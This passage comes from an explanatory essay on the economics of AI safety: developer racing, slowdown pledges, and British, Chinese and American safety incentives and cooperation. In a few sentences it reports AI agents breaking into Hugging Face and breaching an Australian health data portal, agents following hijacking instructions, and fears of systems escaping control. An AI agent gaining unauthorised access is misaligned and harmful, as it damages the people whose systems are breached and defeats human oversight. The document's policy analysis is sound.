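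If researchers reduce the risk per use from 21% to 16% and the example's other settings stay the same, the overall chance of a disaster before the race ends rises from about 4% to about 17%. Each use is safer, but the states now take a risk they used to avoid. Reducing the risk per use to 5%, the lowest value in the example, would lower the overall chance to about 5%, still slightly above the original level of about 4%.

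The same safety advance is more likely to help bitter enemies, who might use the powerful version of the technology even without it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it removes most of the danger, or make a weaker technology safer so that governments prefer it. Their example is autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade them to use the weapons.

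For AI developers, a capability spillover can have a similar effect by making new models quicker to build:

*yearly risk ≈ models released per year × risk per model*

Two models a year with a 1% risk each give a yearly risk of about 2%. If a technique halves the risk per model but also lets developers release four models a year, the yearly risk is still about 2%. If they release six, it rises to 3%.

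This calculation can exaggerate the harm. If developers must build ten dangerous generations of models before they learn to make them safe, the technique halves the risk of each generation, no matter how quickly developers release them. Faster releases then do harm mainly by leaving less time to learn from one model before building the next.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra with new safeguards, despite the model's hacking abilities, shows how hard it is to judge a real safety advance. The safeguards may have exposed the public to more risk if OpenAI would otherwise have withheld the model, but they reduced the risk if competition would have led OpenAI to release it anyway.

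### Developers would suffer too

Some critics think this account of racing gets the incentives wrong. A factory can pollute a river without harming its owners, but an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the developer's owners and staff too. A well-informed, rational developer would therefore have no reason to race towards one. They think the greater danger is that nobody can predict what AI will do once it is widely used, so they would put more effort into studying its effects than into taxing or slowing its development.

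The critics are right that developers have a private reason to avoid the worst disasters. But the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues would also suffer the disaster, and in the two-team example they still accept a 50% chance of it because they care so much about who wins. If *e*, which measures how much they mind a rival winning, were 0.5 or less, the two teams would choose complete safety. The critics' argument therefore works only if developers don't much mind losing to a rival.

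A developer's own loss is also much smaller than the world's. An owner who values his life at $10 billion would count an extra 0.1% chance of extinction as a $10 million loss, far less than a $2 billion gain from getting ahead. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, the same risk costs the world's 8 billion people $8 trillion. Most people also care about others, but an owner would have to care a great deal about strangers to make up the difference.

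Beliefs about rivals can make the problem worse. Two developers may each think their own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 15% chance. Each then believes that winning would make the world safer, and will accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk to win. If both cut corners that much, they create the 15% risk that each was trying to prevent. A developer may also think that other companies will build dangerous systems whatever it does, so it would give up a great deal by stopping and achieve little.

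Discounting makes a distant disaster count for less. Some people also have personal reasons to hurry, besides profit. Suppose someone has a 1% chance each year of dying from a disease that AI could cure. On purely selfish grounds, they would accept up to one percentage point of extra catastrophic risk to get the cure a year sooner, though future generations might object to that trade.

Better information would still help, because overconfidence is part of the problem. By the summer of 2026 several AI executives were saying publicly that the danger had grown, so their companies' behaviour is some evidence of whether knowing about a risk is enough to slow a race.

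### Promises to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the result in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes precautions in proportion to its lead. In June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because some rival would always refuse.

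In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", staff at OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea in September. He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

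Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He did not want to halt training, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
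2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Elon Musk and Hassabis also supported Amodei. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that his company had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

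President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

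### Who had to join

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The main measures stood as follows in early December:

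| Measure | Who has to act | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic had started working with them; OpenAI had promised to |
| Delaying the next training run | Each company | Anthropic had postponed its own from November to January at the earliest |
| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones | Each company | Anthropic was trying it as an experiment |
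| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, with mandatory testing and audits | Congress | Amodei had proposed it |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Rival developers, probably with government help | Several chief executives supported slowing down, but their proposals differed |
| Global coordination | Governments, including those of the United States and China | The two countries had agreed to talk |

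Anthropic could take the first three measures alone, and it kept control of how strict its delay and 14-day wait would be. Tech Trenches points out that the wait exempts safety research and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Evaluators might eventually check this from inside the company. Restraint can still shrink a developer's lead. In October Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June.

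Common limits only work if rivals take part, though not necessarily all of them. In the example of the five developers, suppose three agree to keep testing while the other two hurry. Each of the three loses $2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if everybody hurries, so the agreement leaves them better off. If only two agreed, each would lose $3 billion, more than if everybody hurries. A member of the three-developer pact could still gain $1.5 billion by secretly breaking it, which is why evaluators matter to a joint slowdown. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

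Trump's objection implies that losing would cost far more than this example assumes. If a single holdout could take more than $2 billion from each of the others, even a pact of four would leave its members worse off than an open race. People who think the winner of the AI race will dominate the world therefore have reason to reject any slowdown that leaves out a serious competitor, while those who expect several developers to share the market can accept a partial agreement.

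By late November, Amodei thought only a law could ensure wide compliance, though an American law would not bind developers that operate only in China.

### Racing to the top

Amodei also hopes that competition can spread good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, one developer's safety work raises the private return on safety for the others, much as an ally can spend more on weapons when another ally does, if their weapons are complementary.

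There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but regulation may also have encouraged them to do so. Recruitment is more likely to spread practices that applicants can see than those they can't, such as the monitoring of internal tests.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that Amodei has conceded a company can set a good example from second place. In the earlier model, Anthropic's example is worthwhile only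 if the safety it encourages, γ, outweighs the harm from extra speed, σ. Amodei cites Anthropic's record in support of the strategy, but we can't tell from that record how fast Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't want AI companies to set their own pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every developer slowed down equally, the leader would keep its position for longer, so a company that was behind could reasonably see the proposal as a way to keep it behind.

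## What Britain, China and the United States gain from AI safety at home

Governments would have to agree on any slowdown that binds every serious competitor, and they have only begun to talk. They still do some safety work alone because part of the benefit stays within their borders. Climate economists have studied the same incentive in countries that cut carbon emissions.

### Local air and the global climate

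A country that burns less coal slows climate change for everyone. It also puts less soot and sulphur into the air around its own power stations, so fewer people nearby fall ill. Economists call these local gains ancillary benefits. They go mostly to the country that cuts its emissions, so they can give it enough reason to act even if no other country does.

Suppose closing a coal plant costs a country $100 million. The climate benefit is worth $20 million to that country and $500 million to the rest of the world. If the country considers only its own climate benefit, it keeps the plant open. If cleaner air also saves the country $90 million in health costs, its total benefit from closing the plant is $110 million, so it closes the plant.

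This result may not hold if the country can fit filters to the plant instead. If the filters cost $30 million and save the same $90 million in health costs, the country gains $60 million by fitting them and only $10 million by closing the plant, so it fits the filters and keeps emitting carbon. Similarly, governments can protect themselves from AI by patching their own networks or banning a foreign chatbot, without making any AI system safer.

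Economists including Michael Finus and Dirk Rübbelke have also asked whether ancillary benefits help countries reach a climate agreement. The earlier example of five developers gives some reason for pessimism if we treat the developers as countries. Suppose all five sign a treaty to supply the amount of safety effort that is best for the group. If one leaves, the other four cut back to the amount that is best for those four.

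| Domestic benefit per unit of effort | Each country's gain if all five stay | Gain of a country that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 54 |

Leaving is worth 4 in both rows. A country gets its domestic benefit whether or not it belongs to the treaty, so the benefit doesn't reduce the incentive to leave. In this model, a treaty can have at most three members without one of them gaining by leaving, however large the domestic benefit is.

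### When one country would pay for everyone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson described a more hopeful case, which he called a "privileged" group. At least one member of such a group gains so much from a public good that it would provide some of it even if it had to pay the whole cost. The residents of the dark street were a privileged group for the first lamp, because one of them gained enough from it to pay for it alone, but not for the second.

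Suppose a programme to test dangerous AI models costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of expected damage worldwide. A country that would suffer a quarter of the damage saves $2.5 billion, so it pays for the programme, but a country that would suffer 3% saves only $0.3 billion and doesn't. Doubling the programme would cost another $1 billion and prevent another $3 billion of damage. Even the country with the larger share would save only $0.75 billion, so neither country pays for the expansion.

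Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might treat AI safety this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. They warn that governments acting separately could provoke one another to race, cancelling some of the benefit. A rich country also can't make a foreign laboratory careful by spending more at home, whereas it could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf.

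### What a state can keep

| Benefit to the state | Where it comes from | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of its own networks and citizens | Finding weaknesses before attackers do | Helps them if the repair reaches them too |
| Reliable military systems | Testing weapons and planning tools | Fewer accidents, but possibly more use |
| Political control | Restricting what chatbots may tell the public | Little benefit, and possibly exported censorship |
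| Industrial reputation | Showing foreign buyers that its products are dependable | Buyers gain and competing exporters lose |
| Early warning | Learning what new models can do before their release | Depends on whether the state shares it |

Early warning is probably the easiest of these benefits to keep or share at will. A government that learns of a flaw in hospital software can choose to tell only its own hospitals. It may even want the flaw to remain unfixed abroad if its intelligence services can use it.

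### Britain: testing as cyber defence

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence laboratory. The new priorities seem to be largely ones that a security service can use.

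Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models, often before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed software flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. Advance notice of a new hacking ability gives British hospitals and utilities longer to prepare, but foreign hospitals benefit only if someone shares the warning with them.

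Other parts of the institute's work also benefit people in other countries. Its testers reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. When a developer fixes one of these weaknesses, the fix protects people wherever the model is sold. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. An international network of safety institutes used it in a joint trial, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

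Domestic security doesn't explain all of Britain's spending on AI safety. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million alignment research fund, and some of that money won't make British networks safer soon, if ever. Britain has roughly 3% of the world economy, so it gets very little of the worldwide benefit from safer models. It may value the reputation and influence that come from leading the field, or it may care about the problem itself.

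But Britain has little power to act on bad evaluation results. Most leading developers are American, and one that dislikes an evaluation can ignore it or stop giving Britain access to its models.

### China: stability inside the border

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft in December 2025, covering services that imitate a human personality and engage emotionally with users in mainland China. The draft required providers to look for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. It also banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours.

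Some of these measures address the same kind of harm as the lawsuits over GPT-4o. A company might lose little money when a few users become dependent on its chatbot, but a government has to deal with their families, their medical care and any public anger. The Chinese government therefore has a stronger reason than the company to prevent the harm, even without lawsuits.

These protections apply only within the country, so a teenager in Jakarta who uses a Chinese company's chatbot gets them only if the company finds it cheaper to run one version everywhere. A government that values stability may also count a chatbot as safer when it conceals an embarrassing fact, even though this leaves its users worse off.

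China's policy on the most powerful models combines domestic and global concerns. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe and controllable. That September a national standards committee released non-binding guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which covers threats to social order as well as AI that escapes human control or helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Bucknall and colleagues report that a think tank under the industry ministry has published voluntary safety commitments signed by several leading Chinese developers.

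A runaway system in a Chinese laboratory would probably threaten China early on, so the government's interest in order gives it a reason to prevent one, which should make the rest of the world somewhat safer. The incentive is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If someone abroad removes the safeguards from a Chinese model and uses it against a foreign city, China may suffer little harm. Restricting such releases could also reduce China's influence. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Those partners might favor safer models, but they might care more about price.

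### The United States: reliability without delay

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and looks for hidden problems in foreign AI. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to derail them. The finding was useful to American buyers and probably helped American developers' sales. Because the centre published it, buyers in other countries could use it too.

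Defence is another domestic reason for safety research. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for work on interpretability, control and robustness, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the department's January 2026 AI strategy said moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

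A reliable weapon hits the target its commander chose, which may spare some foreign civilians from a malfunction but doesn't protect the people the commander meant to hit.

The Trump administration has been less interested in safety measures that take time. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

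If Bessent is right, greater capability is itself a security benefit that the country keeps for itself. A government that believes this will fund safety research that makes AI more useful and resist measures that mainly slow AI down.

This matters because the United States is the most obvious candidate to make the world a privileged group. It has the largest economy and most of the leading developers, so it would gain a great deal from careful laboratories and could regulate them directly. In the earlier example, the large country gained $1.5 billion after paying for the testing programme. If it thought the delay would also shrink its lead over China, and valued that loss at $5 billion, it would refuse to fund the programme.

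### Harm that falls abroad

Each of these governments has much less reason to prevent attacks on other countries' hospitals than on its own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching one of its government health data portals. An American official counting only domestic losses would have put the damage at zero. As an ally, Australia can complain, but poorer or less friendly countries may have nobody to complain to.

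Offensive hacking is worse because a state that uses AI to break into foreign networks gains from the harm, which gives it a domestic reason to keep that dangerous capability. It also has no domestic reason to consider the extra risk that rushing AI development creates for people elsewhere, even though its rivals may rush in response.

Human extinction would harm every country, so every government has some reason to prevent it. But if each counted only its own citizens, China would count about 17% of the people alive today, the United States about 4% and Britain less than 1%. None would count future generations in other countries.

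### What rivals can share

An accident in a rival's laboratory could still hurt a country, so it may gain by making the rival safer. Roughly,

*gain from sharing = harm avoided at home − lead given away − cost of exposed secrets*

Suppose a country has a new AI safety method and faces a 2% chance each year that a rival's accident will do it $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so if giving the rival the method would remove a fifth of the risk, sharing it is worth $2 billion to the country. The country should therefore share the method, unless doing so would also help the rival catch up. If that would cost the country $3 billion, it will keep the method secret.

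The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety that have the same advantage. They considered four dangers of working with a rival: the research could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They then applied these to four kinds of work:

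| Area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a hidden backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side may shape the standard to favour its own industry |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build harmful systems, or tamper with it |
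| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking skills | Testing techniques can raise performance; the tests may reveal secrets |

They judged verification and protocols less difficult than the other areas. Verification usually confirms a claim one side has already made, so it needn't reveal anything new about how a model works. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. But evaluations can improve the models they measure, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's best performance. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

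These categories are broad, and the details of the work matter more than the category it falls under. Rivals can test chatbots for false or biased statements without exchanging military secrets, while formal verification might reveal properties of a model that even its developer didn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation and don't advise governments to avoid the harder areas.

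The safety work that is easiest to share is not always the most valuable. Sharing a protocol that contains only common knowledge gives away no lead, but it may not make anyone much safer. Verification looks more promising because it could support agreements that neither government would otherwise trust, including limits on the pace of AI development.

Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

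### The American and Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out American limits on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

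Neither commits anyone to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", in a post quoted by Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They held the first session during the September trade talks and planned another before the end of November.

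On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Incident reporting is one of the easier subjects on the agenda, and testing is one of the harder ones. Much will depend on which tests they discuss. In September Bessent had mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments want to avoid these dangers, but detailed tests for them could also teach a rival how to build weapons.

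Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

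On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. It also reports that growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may have made him more willing to cooperate, though he didn't give them as his reason.

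At the same press conference, Trump repeated his earlier claim that whoever wins at AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. The joint-products argument would predict this, with the United States sharing the work that protects it from Chinese accidents and keeping to itself the work that helps it stay ahead.

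The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to share. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

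A government's main private reason to report such an accident is that the other side might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital, and China traces the shutdown to the United States. Suppose also that, without an explanation, there is a 50% chance that China retaliates and does $1 billion of damage. If a prompt American report lowers that chance to 10%, it reduces the expected loss from $500 million to $100 million.

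When China has an 80% chance of tracing the attack by itself, silence costs the United States

*0.8 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $400 million*

and it does better to report. When the chance of tracing is only 10%, silence costs $50 million, so a government that cared only about its own losses would say nothing. The hospital would then have to find the fault without help, and other Chinese hospitals would get no warning.
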